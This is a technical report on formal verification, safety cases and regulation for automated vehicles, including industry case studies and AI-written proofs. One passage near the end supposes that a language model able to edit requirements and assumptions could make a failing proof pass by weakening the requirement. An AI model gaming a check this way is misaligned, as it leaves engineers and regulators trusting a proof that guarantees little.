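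In earlier work, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues used the same division to decide how fast a finished car may drive. In one example, simulations show a 5 per cent chance of an impact at 10 to 20 km/h when the car travels at 60 km/h. One such impact every 200,000 hours is too many, so the car must drive more slowly. Krook and colleagues instead wanted to derive requirements for the components before anyone builds them.

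### Proving "no impact"

The theorems in the earlier examples are either true or false, so they cannot express a limit of 1 per cent. Krook and colleagues therefore leave the probability out at first and strengthen the goal to "there are no impacts with pedestrians". In linear temporal logic, this is G ¬*collision*, where ¬ means "not". The proof uses four models:

| Part | Model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
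| ODD | *v* ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ *v*<sub>p</sub> ≤ 10 | The car does not reverse, and the pedestrian's sideways speed *v*<sub>p</sub> stays within limits |
| Sensing | Within sensor range, *x̂*<sub>p</sub> − *x*<sub>p</sub> ≤ ε | The estimated position *x̂*<sub>p</sub> is at most ε beyond the true position *x*<sub>p</sub> |
| Planning | ¬*safe* → *a*<sub>req</sub> = *a*<sub>min</sub> | If the safety test fails, the planner requests full braking |
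| Acting | *a* ≤ *a*<sub>req</sub> + δ | The car brakes at most δ more weakly than requested |

The sensing model's second condition is that a pedestrian ahead of the car never appears to be behind it. The acting model applies only to requests within the car's physical limits.

Because the pedestrian can change speed at any moment, the proof has to cover someone who waits at the kerb and steps out at the worst possible time. To be proved safe, a controller must slow down before the pedestrian steps out. The paper leaves the test *safe* undefined and assumes that a proof exists, because it is about the argument around the proof. Selvaraj and colleagues had already verified a similar controller for driving within a lane.

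### Putting the probability back

If all four models are accurate during an encounter, the theorem excludes an impact. Every impact therefore involves at least one violated model, and if violations occur in at most 1 per cent of encounters, so do impacts. Krook and colleagues divide this allowance among sensing, planning and acting. They chose their shares arbitrarily, and the ones below are also invented:

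| Component | Share of encounters in which its model may fail | Failures in 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.6% | 6 |
| Planning | 0.1% | 1 |
| Acting | 0.3% | 3 |
| Total | 1.0% | 10 |

A thousand encounters occur in 10 million hours, and the norm allows ten impacts in that time. The calculation is cautious because many violations are harmless, such as braking slightly too weakly for a pedestrian who is still far away.

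The shares apply to encounters, not to individual camera images. If an encounter lasts five seconds and the camera takes ten images a second, the network processes 50 images and could make an error on any of them. An error in 0.1 per cent of images could then affect up to 5 per cent of encounters, far more than the sensing share allows.

### What recorded data can show

Dividing the requirement means that teams can verify some components without driving the complete car:

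| Part | How to verify it |
|---|---|
| Sensing | Largely on recorded data |
| Planning | Largely by comparing inputs with outputs |
| Acting | With the vehicle in motion, but separately from the other components |
| ODD | No evidence in the example |

The sensing model only compares an estimated position with a true one, so the team need not record near-collisions. The team can collect the data before the planner exists and keep using them after the planner changes. Testing the whole car does not offer this advantage, because a new planner changes how each encounter ends. The recorded pedestrians must behave as the ODD model assumes.

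The amount of data is still a problem. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.6 per cent takes about 500 encounters without a failure, by the calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to road deaths. At one encounter every 10,000 hours, that requires five million hours of driving. Recordings of people on the pavement can help, since the sensing model applies to anyone within range, but only if the sensors work equally well for people on the road.

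ISO 26262 sets no failure rate for software, so developing a planner to ASIL D does not provide evidence for the figure of 0.1 per cent. A proof that the code always carries out the planning model would be more convincing. The planner's remaining failures would then come mainly from hardware, for which engineers do have failure rates, and almost the whole allowance could go to sensing.

### Correlated failures and unknown rates

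Heavy rain can blind a camera and make the road slippery at the same time. Krook and colleagues do not discuss such correlations, but adding the shares gives a valid limit with or without them. With the shares above, the probability that at least one model fails is

- 1.0% if two models never fail in the same encounter
- 0.997% if the failures are independent
- 0.6% if planning and acting fail only when sensing fails too.

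Correlation would matter if the team multiplied rates. Two sensors that each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians will both miss only 0.01 per cent if their errors are independent, but up to 1 per cent if they miss the same people. A team that uses redundancy to justify the sensing share must therefore show that the sensors' errors are independent.

The sum is also accurate only if its rates reflect the mix of conditions in which the car will drive. Suppose sensing fails in 10 per cent of encounters on rainy nights and in 0.1 per cent of all others. If rainy nights account for 5 per cent of encounters, the overall rate is about 0.6 per cent. If they account for only 1 per cent of the recorded encounters, the team will measure about 0.2 per cent.

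### Fast impacts and fast pedestrians

Krook and colleagues propose the same kind of argument for the other impact speeds. This makes the requirement much stricter than the 1 per cent in the example, because the theorem doesn't cover how fast the car is travelling when a model fails. A car that never detects the pedestrian could hit them at 70 km/h. Unless the team has evidence about severity, it has to count every violation against the norm for impacts above 40 km/h, which allows one in 100,000 encounters.

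A team could relax this with a separate theorem for fast impacts. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 70 km/h needs 31.5 metres to stop but only 21.2 metres to slow to 40 km/h. A proof that rules out only impacts above 40 km/h could therefore allow later detection, and the strictest limit would apply to a sensing model with weaker assumptions.

The ODD model has no share of the 1 per cent. Krook and colleagues mark it as an assumption without evidence and say that a real safety case would have to validate it for the relevant roads. If pedestrians moved faster than the model allows in 0.5 per cent of encounters, the total would rise to 1.5 per cent. The straightforward fix is to give the ODD model a share too and reduce the other shares.

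The paper gives the pedestrian's maximum speed as 10 without a unit, and how often the car must slow down depends heavily on which unit is meant. When a 4.5-metre car at 70 km/h reaches the last point at which it can still stop, it needs another 1.85 seconds to get completely past the pedestrian. Someone moving at 10 m/s covers 18.5 metres in that time, so the car would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement. At 10 km/h the distance is 5.1 metres, but children can run faster than 10 km/h. Assuming a lower maximum speed lets the car slow down less often, but makes it more likely that a real pedestrian will exceed that speed.

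Krook and colleagues present the method as one possible structure and call for case studies of complex systems. They also mention probabilistic model checking, which assigns probabilities to the steps of a model to calculate how likely a bad outcome is. It could distinguish harmless violations from dangerous ones, but would need more detailed figures.

### Checking the argument itself

The pedestrian argument follows a suggestion from earlier work, including Rushby's *Formalism in Safety Cases* (2010). As Krook and colleagues summarise it, a formal model that includes the assumptions about the surroundings lets reviewers concentrate on the evidence instead of checking how engineers divided the requirements. Rushby also recognised that probabilistic requirements are a challenge for formal methods. One way to address this is to limit how often the assumptions may fail.

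Another gap is that the prover or the underlying logic could contain an error, which would make the proof unreliable. Krook and colleagues leave this to a generic argument by Habli and Kelly (2009) for justifying formal analysis. Tool qualification can support that argument, but it does not produce a failure rate that engineers could add to the other shares.

Software can check some of the reasoning in a safety case. *Trusta* (Chen, Deng and Du, 2023) mentions that the case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents, which makes errors easy to miss. The tool it describes attaches a formula to each claim and uses solvers such as Z3 to check whether the smaller claims imply the larger one. If someone raised the acting share to 0.5 per cent without lowering another, a solver would report that the total could reach 1.2 per cent. It would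 not detect that the ODD has no share unless the formula included the ODD.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, is meant to expose such omissions. It requires developers to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false, and either refute them or openly accept the remaining risk. Chen and colleagues describe five kinds of step from which developers build the argument. The pedestrian case could use all of them:

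| Step | Use in the pedestrian case |
|---|---|
| Concretion (make a claim specific) | Replace "safe for pedestrians" with the risk norms |
| Decomposition (split a claim) | Treat each impact speed and type of road separately |
| Calculation | Divide 10,000 by 1,000,000 hours |
| Substitution (replace a claim with a more useful one) | Replace "few impacts" with "few violations of the models" |
| Evidence incorporation | Add the proof and the test results |

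A side claim states why a step is valid. The side claim for the substitution is the theorem that no impact occurs while the models hold. Possible defeaters include a running child, too few recordings of rainy nights, and a model in which the pedestrian always moves out of the way.

Assurance 2.0 makes doubts visible but does not provide a complete list of them. Chen and colleagues consider its lack of a standard way to divide up claims a weakness. Their template covers people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment in each of three phases (requirements, verification and after deployment). This may remind a team to consider the weather, but the team still has to identify specific cases, such as the child, itself.

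### Keeping the proof and the argument in step

A safety case can become outdated after any software update. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, cite a survey that found that maintaining safety cases is largely manual, costly and prone to error. They built a plug-in that regenerates part of a GSN argument whenever the properties or results change in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear store and slows down or halts when radiation exceeds set thresholds.

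The automation is partial. Engineers still have to update the links to a second verification tool by hand, and monitoring the robot in operation is so far only a proposal. Each monitored assumption would have an identifier linking it to a goal in the argument, and the goal would reopen if the robot's measurements violated the assumption. After a software change, engineers would classify each affected goal as valid, invalid or uncertain and decide whether to repeat a proof, a simulation or a review.

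The idea would suit the pedestrian case. If recordings from cars in service showed that the brakes violate the acting model in 0.5 per cent of encounters instead of 0.3, the theorem would remain true but the total would rise to 1.2 per cent. The goal would no longer be supported, and the engineers could improve the brakes, reduce another share of the total or lower the car's speed. They could also choose a larger δ, but this would change the model and require a new proof.

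### Who judges the case

Compliance with ISO 26262 does not give a driverless car permission to use public roads. The United Nations' vehicle forum approved new rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. They come in two versions with similar technical content, and China has a standard of its own:

| Rule | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Binding in countries that apply it | Countries can object until the end of January 2027 |
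| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Template for national rules | Adopted on 24 June 2026 |
| China's GB 44721 | Mandatory | Applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028 |

The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which fails if more than one-fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) instead said entry into force was expected after about a month.

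The safety case is the main document under the UN rules. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes it as a set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under Regulation No. 185, a national type-approval authority judges the case before the manufacturer can sell the car. Under the Global Technical Regulation, the procedure depends on the country. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and that the draft set no numerical performance limits and required no particular technology.

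A manufacturer would therefore have to justify the risk norm as well as the proof. A norm taken from national accident statistics may be too lenient, because those statistics include drunk and distracted drivers, whereas the UN benchmark is a careful driver.

None of these accounts of the UN rules mentions credit for formal proofs. A proof can support a claim in the safety case, but the manufacturer also has to validate the system in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. Sidley notes that authorities may demand further tests if the evidence does not convince them. The manufacturer therefore has to settle with the authority whether a proof may replace any of the tests.

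According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a guidance document of November 2026 covers the structure of safety cases, and the next phase of the UN work may revisit how manufacturers generate evidence for them. An earlier proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would clarify that the examples in the guidance are not compulsory and that each safety case must be assessed on its own merits. This would allow a proof-based argument but not guarantee that an authority accepts it.

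China's standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems but not automated parking. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests. The article does not mention proofs. At a UN meeting in January, China's representative said the national rule was based on the UN draft and had more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

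Some of those provisions would suit a model checker. If the person in a Level 3 car does not take over when asked, the system must try to stop at the roadside, or in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It may be reactivated only after someone has restarted the car. A model checker could search every sequence of modes for one in which the system switches itself on again before that restart, although the manufacturer would still have to run the required tests.

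## Where has industry used these methods, and what did they find and cost?

Most published uses of formal verification on vehicle software are trials, on modules of about a hundred to a few thousand lines of code. They differ in how close the software was to a product:

| Company | Software | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Components of the DriveOS operating system, written in SPARK | Certified product |
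| Scania | Modules for steering, steering fluid and a gearbox | Truck software, verified in research projects |
| BMW | Logic that switches to a backup channel | System in road testing |
| Zenuity | Lane-change module | Existing company code, verified in a research study |
| Bosch and Cariad | Lane-change decisions of a highway planner | Planner code, with errors replayed in a simulator |
| Zenseact | Controller for driving within a lane | Model of a design |
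| Ford | Driveline and clutch control | Research and development prototypes |

Only NVIDIA's entry concerns a certified product, and none describes a proof of the planning code in a driverless taxi that carries passengers. The theorems about Mobileye's RSS rules do not show that Mobileye's code follows those rules. Developers have little commercial reason to publish internal verification results, so the table can't show who else uses formal methods.

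### Steering software at Scania

In 2015 and 2016, a Swedish programme sent academics to work in industry one day a week for half a year. At Scania, a maker of heavy trucks and buses, Gurov, Lidström and colleagues tried to verify the code for the secondary power steering, which takes over if the primary system fails (*Deductive Functional Verification of Safety-Critical Embedded C-Code*, 2017). Scania was interested partly because of its plans for autonomous trucks.

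The module has 1,400 lines of C in ten functions and contains no loops. The team used VCC, a deductive verifier from Microsoft Research that checks contracts in much the same way as Frama-C's WP. Scania's document listed 27 requirements for the module:

| Requirements | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 10 | Proved |
| 3 | Suitable for proof, but the team ran out of time |
| 5 | Left out because they depended on other modules |
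| 3 | Left out because they concerned behaviour over time |
| 6 | Left out because they belonged to another module |

The proofs revealed no functional errors in the code, but formalising the requirements revealed an omission in the requirements document. Many requirements set a variable under some condition, for example "if the parking brake is not set, switch the electric motor on". Several requirements can set the same variable, so they may contradict each other or fail to cover a case. Two appeared to contradict each other, but they were meant to be evaluated in a certain order, which the document didn't state.

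VCC checked the whole module in 165 seconds, but the team took 1 to 1.5 person-months to write the roughly 700 lines of annotations it needed, after they had already formalised the requirements and learned the tool. Much of this work had little to do with steering. C stores a variable with two named values, such as "set" and "not set", as an integer that can also hold other values, so the team often had to add annotations proving that it held only those two. VCC also required annotations about which memory each function may use. When a proof failed, VCC highlighted the unproved line but did not show why it had failed.

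Another difficulty was that the requirements mention quantities that do not exist in the program. For example, "the vehicle is moving without primary power steering" is a useful intermediate idea, but the code may never store it. Gurov and colleagues represented such ideas by ghost variables, which exist only for the proof, and found two ways to give them values:

- Annotate the code wherever it calculates the corresponding quantity. This makes the proof fast but ties the annotations to one version of the code.
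- Write a separate ghost program that calculates all the quantities from the inputs. Software could generate this program from the requirements, but the verifier then has to work out how it relates to the real code, which takes longer.

### Two smaller modules in 2026

Scania's later work uses Frama-C. Amilon and colleagues verified a module that warns the driver when the steering fluid runs low and another that blocks a gearbox when shifting could make the engine of an electric vehicle run too fast. The fluid module can be compared with the earlier steering module:

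| | Power steering, 2017 | Fluid warning, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C code | 1,400 lines | 88 lines |
| Annotations and specifications | About 700 lines | 271 lines |
| Result | 10 of 27 requirements proved | All 80 generated formulas proved |
| Computing time | 165 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Human effort | 1 to 1.5 person-months for annotation | About 2 person-weeks in total |

The 2026 estimate is higher per line of code than the 2017 estimate, but it includes formalising the requirements, which the 2017 estimate leaves out. The length of the code is also a poor guide to the effort. Both of the newer modules exchange data with the rest of the truck through a shared database, and the team had to build a mathematical model of this database before it could prove anything. The two modules use different versions of the database, so the team also had to adapt the model.

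Amilon and colleagues struggled to write the contracts for the fluid module because the original requirements document was of poor quality and relied on unwritten Scania conventions. They resolved the ambiguities by reading the existing code, which risks copying the code's errors into the contracts.

Two person-weeks is reasonable for one critical module, but if a truck had 200 such modules, verifying them all at this rate would take eight or nine person-years. Teams would save some of this time by reusing contracts for shared functions, as Amilon and colleagues partly did. Scania's researchers have also developed AutoDeduct, a tool that infers the contracts of helper functions.

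### Ford's driveline and clutch software

In a two-year project with Ford, researchers at RWTH Aachen University examined whether a model checker can handle C code generated from Simulink diagrams (Berger, Katoen and colleagues, 2018, *Verifying Auto-generated C Code from Simulink*). They applied the commercial model checker BTC EmbeddedPlatform to two prototypes. One decides when to open and close the driveline, and the other calculates how much torque the clutch should transmit.

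Westhofen, Berger and Katoen (2020), in *Benchmarking Software Model Checkers on Automotive Code*, repeated the analysis with a newer version of the tool. They had translated 116 written requirements by hand into 179 properties, nearly all of which must hold at the end of every cycle:

| | Driveline | Clutch |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of C | 1,354 | 2,517 |
| Properties | 105 | 74 |
| Proved | 59 | 41 |
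| Violated | 23 | 20 |
| No final answer | 23 | 13 |
| Average time for an answer | 17 seconds | 308 seconds |

In most inconclusive cases, the tool found no violation within a limited number of cycles but could not prove that none could occur in any cycle.

The 43 violations, about a quarter of all properties, are harder to interpret because the mistake may be in either the code or the formal property. The models also contained only the controller, without a car that responds to it. Unless engineers restrict the inputs, a model checker can test the controller with a sequence that no car could produce, such as a speed that jumps from 0 to 100 km/h in one cycle. Westhofen and colleagues do not report how many violations were real defects, so the figures don't show how many errors Ford would have missed without the tool.

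### Free model checkers on the same code

Westhofen and colleagues also tried eleven open-source model checkers that had entered the 2019 round of an annual software verification competition. Each tool had up to two hours of processor time per property:

| Tool | Properties with a definite answer |
|---|---|
| BTC EmbeddedPlatform | 80% |
| CBMC with a small extension | 63% |
| CBMC and UltimateTaipan | About 20% each |
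| ESBMC | 10% |
| The other eight | At most 5% each |

The tools often ran out of time or memory. The clutch code has 775 global variables, many of them floating-point numbers, and it manipulates individual bits, which can force a solver to treat each bit as a separate unknown. But some failures had simpler causes. ESBMC passed faulty input to its solver on 97 per cent of the driveline properties. Another tool stopped at a named constant it did not recognise.

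The extension that raised CBMC's result from 20 to 63 per cent is called *k*-induction, and Westhofen and colleagues describe their version as almost trivial. It combines two checks:

1. The requirement holds in the first *k* cycles after the program starts.
2. If the requirement has held in any *k* cycles in a row, it also holds in the next one. These cycles may start from any state, even one the program can never reach.

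Together the checks prove the requirement for every cycle, and nobody has to find an invariant.

The tool can prove the requirement for the repaired brake monitor, whose count stops at 3, with *k* = 3 but not with *k* = 1. With *k* = 1, it can start from an impossible state in which two messages are missing but the count is 0. A third missing message raises the count only to 1, so the monitor does not request the backup and the check fails. With *k* = 3, either such a start violates the requirement within the three assumed cycles, which excludes it, or a message arrives and removes the mismatch.

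The second check always fails for the faulty monitor, because the tool can start from a count that wraps round to zero in the last cycle. The tool therefore never reports a proof. The first check finds the fault if the computer gets as far as 256 cycles.

Westhofen and colleagues' version works only for programs with a single endless main loop whose body always finishes within a known number of steps. This excludes most general software but fits many vehicle controllers. The researchers attribute part of BTC's success to similar specialisation. A company that chooses a tool by its score in a general competition could therefore pick one that suits its software poorly.

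The tools also gave conflicting answers on 18 of the 74 clutch properties. In 16 of these cases, UltimateTaipan alone reported a violation. For two driveline properties, CBMC found a violation in the second cycle, while BTC found none in ten cycles. Both properties test whether two floating-point numbers are equal, and the tools may have assumed different precision for intermediate results. If so, both answers could be correct, and the car's behaviour would depend on its compiler and processor. Westhofen and colleagues did not settle the conflicts by hand because the code was too complex. A team that has to justify its confidence in a tool under ISO 26262 can use such disagreements as evidence of which results need a closer look.

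These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers ran the open-source tools in March 2019, and developers have since fixed several of the errors the researchers reported. Nobody outside the project can repeat the comparison, because Ford's code is confidential. Newer results come from other programs, such as two modules from Scania. Frama-C proved every formula for those modules in seconds, after people had written the contracts.

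### What a proved operating system costs

When a learned planner and its checker share a computer, the operating system has to isolate them from each other. seL4, a small operating-system kernel, is attractive for vehicles because isolating programs is one of its main tasks and it has a proof that its C code meets its specification.

*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and 435 lines of code per person-year. Scania's steering module took far less work per line, but the team proved only ten requirements, and the code had no loops. A kernel manages memory for other programs, so its proof has to describe a much more complicated state.

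A carmaker that adopts seL4 does not have to repeat this work, but it has to check whether the proof applies to the kernel in its cars. The theorem covers only particular processors and build settings. If engineers switch on a feature outside the proof or modify the kernel's code, the proof no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't cover the device drivers and driving software that run on top of the kernel. An assessor who reads that a car "uses seL4" therefore still needs to know the exact version, processor and settings.

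### Proofs written by AI

Language models have sharply reduced the work needed to write proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the verification company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for bugs by running programs on huge numbers of generated inputs.

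Each library in OSS-Fuzz has small test programs that pass an arbitrary input to it. The project turned these tests into theorems, each covering every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 such theorems in a few weeks, and that the kernel of the theorem prover Rocq checked them. The theorems are about the compiled program, so they do not depend on a compiler being correct.

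*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) describes proofs that total 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026), a Russian news report, adds that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in a widely used library for reading XML files.

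Rocq checks each step of the 180 million lines of proof, so nobody has to read them. People still have to read the theorems, which are much weaker than the one about seL4. They exclude crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, much like a proof at SPARK's Silver level, so the proof can succeed even if the program computes a wrong result, unless an assertion in the test program rules that result out.

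Two other conditions limit what the project implies for vehicles. Its theorems assume a single-threaded program, whereas driving software usually runs many tasks at once. They also concern programs that read one input and exit. A brake controller keeps running, so a comparable theorem would need an invariant. Language models can propose invariants too, as the experiments with KeYmaera X showed, so this second limit is more a matter of further work than an obstacle in principle.

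Theorem's *lf-lean* reports a speed-up of 350 times over manual verification for translating material from Rocq to another prover, Lean, and proving each translation correct. People defined once what makes a translation correct, and a program then generated the specification for every item. Fewer specifications for vehicle software can be generated this way because, although a general rule such as "no overflow" applies to every function, the conditions for blocking a gearbox apply only to that gearbox.

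### AI-written code for trucks

At Scania, language models have written vehicle code for a verifier to check. Amilon and colleagues gave two models the written description of a module, the list of outside functions it may call, and the necessary definitions. Frama-C then tried to prove the contracts that the researchers had written. Other tools checked the MISRA coding rules and the module's use of outside functions:

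| Model | Module | Lines of C | Contracts | MISRA rules | Outside functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gearbox | 93 | Proved | Passed | Passed |
| GPT-4o | Gearbox | 37 | Proved | Failed | Passed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Fluid warning | 179 | Not proved in time | Failed | Passed |
| GPT-4o | Fluid warning | 83 | Not proved in time | Failed | Passed |

Claude's gearbox module was the only generated code that satisfied every check, although the paper's introduction refers to such code more generally. The MISRA failures are less worrying than the others, because the gearbox code written by Scania's engineers also failed that check. Scania uses an adapted version of the MISRA rules, and most of the violations in its engineers' code were missing braces.

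The unproved contracts matter more. Frama-C proved the engineers' version of the fluid module in 8 seconds but could not prove the generated versions in ten minutes. The generated code may still be correct but arranged in a way that makes the proof harder, or it may lack annotations that the verifier needs. In either case, a team could not use it as proved code.

These were preliminary experiments with a handful of runs, and both companies have since released much stronger models, so the results are a poor guide to how often a current model would succeed. The verifier did work as a filter, since it accepted some of the generated modules and did not accept the rest. Amilon and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a model receives error messages from the compiler and verifier and tries again, which should raise the success rate.

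### When "verified" means very little

A high success rate can be misleading if nobody looks at what the verifier proved. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write 1,640 solutions to small programming tasks in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They followed a method from an earlier paper. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but most of the accepted programs had no contract worth the name:

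| Accepted programs | Share |
|---|---|
| No postcondition | 94.7% |
| A postcondition that does not use the separate specification | 3.4% |
| A postcondition that uses the separate specification | 1.9% |

The verifier had shown only that the programs in the first group were well formed, terminated and broke none of Dafny's basic rules. The second group may include useful guarantees, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate file. So between 1.9 and 5.3 per cent of the accepted programs came with a proof about their results, and some of those proofs may have been weak. The low share was mostly due to the method, because Claude was not asked for a postcondition and the example in the prompt did not have one.

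Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own method, which rejects any program whose contract does not refer to the specification. Of the programs that passed, 11 per cent in one set of tasks and 15 per cent in another still failed hidden tests. One reason is probably that some specifications are too weak. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies the specification but gives the wrong answer for 5, 3 and 7.

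These were general programming exercises, not vehicle software, but a weak contract for the brake limiter would have the same effect. A supplier that reports "99 per cent verified" should also report how many requirements the contracts cover and who checked them. Tests are still useful for proved code, because a test with an independently chosen expected result can expose a weak contract.

### The work left for people

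*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* argues that people will no longer need to review AI-written code, because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof. The checker does remove the need to review the proof, but people must still review the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) report in *The proof is in the spec* that AI now does much of the proof work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification services. They find that the bottleneck is now writing specifications, building models and choosing assumptions.

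At Scania, about one day of the two person-weeks spent on each module went into the list of permitted calls, and almost all the rest went into the functional contracts. A model that writes perfect C code would therefore save very little of that time. Using a model to draft the contracts could save more, but an engineer would still have to compare each draft with what the truck should do. If the requirements document doesn't specify this, as happened with the fluid module, the engineer has to ask the people who designed the function.

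When a proof fails, someone also has to decide whether to change the code, the requirement or the assumed inputs, as with each of Ford's 43 violations. A language model can explain the counterexample and suggest a repair. But if it can edit all three, it can make the proof succeed by weakening the requirement, so a team should not let it edit the requirements or assumptions.

Proofs also have to be maintained. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), which draws on interviews with practitioners in industry and universities, identifies proof maintenance as a critical problem that researchers have neglected. AI should help with redoing a proof after a small change to the code, since the task is well defined and the result can be checked automatically. It helps less when the change affects the contract or the model of the surroundings.

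More than 50 companies and research institutes have joined AI4SDV, a European project on AI-assisted development of vehicle software. idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) reports that the project's long-term goal is for AI to support up to 80 per cent of engineering tasks. Jan Reich, who heads safety engineering at Fraunhofer IESE, one of the institutes involved, warns that faster development achieves little if the safety case then takes months to catch up. The institute is studying how AI can trace the effects of a change through the safety case, and how engineers can review and correct its output.
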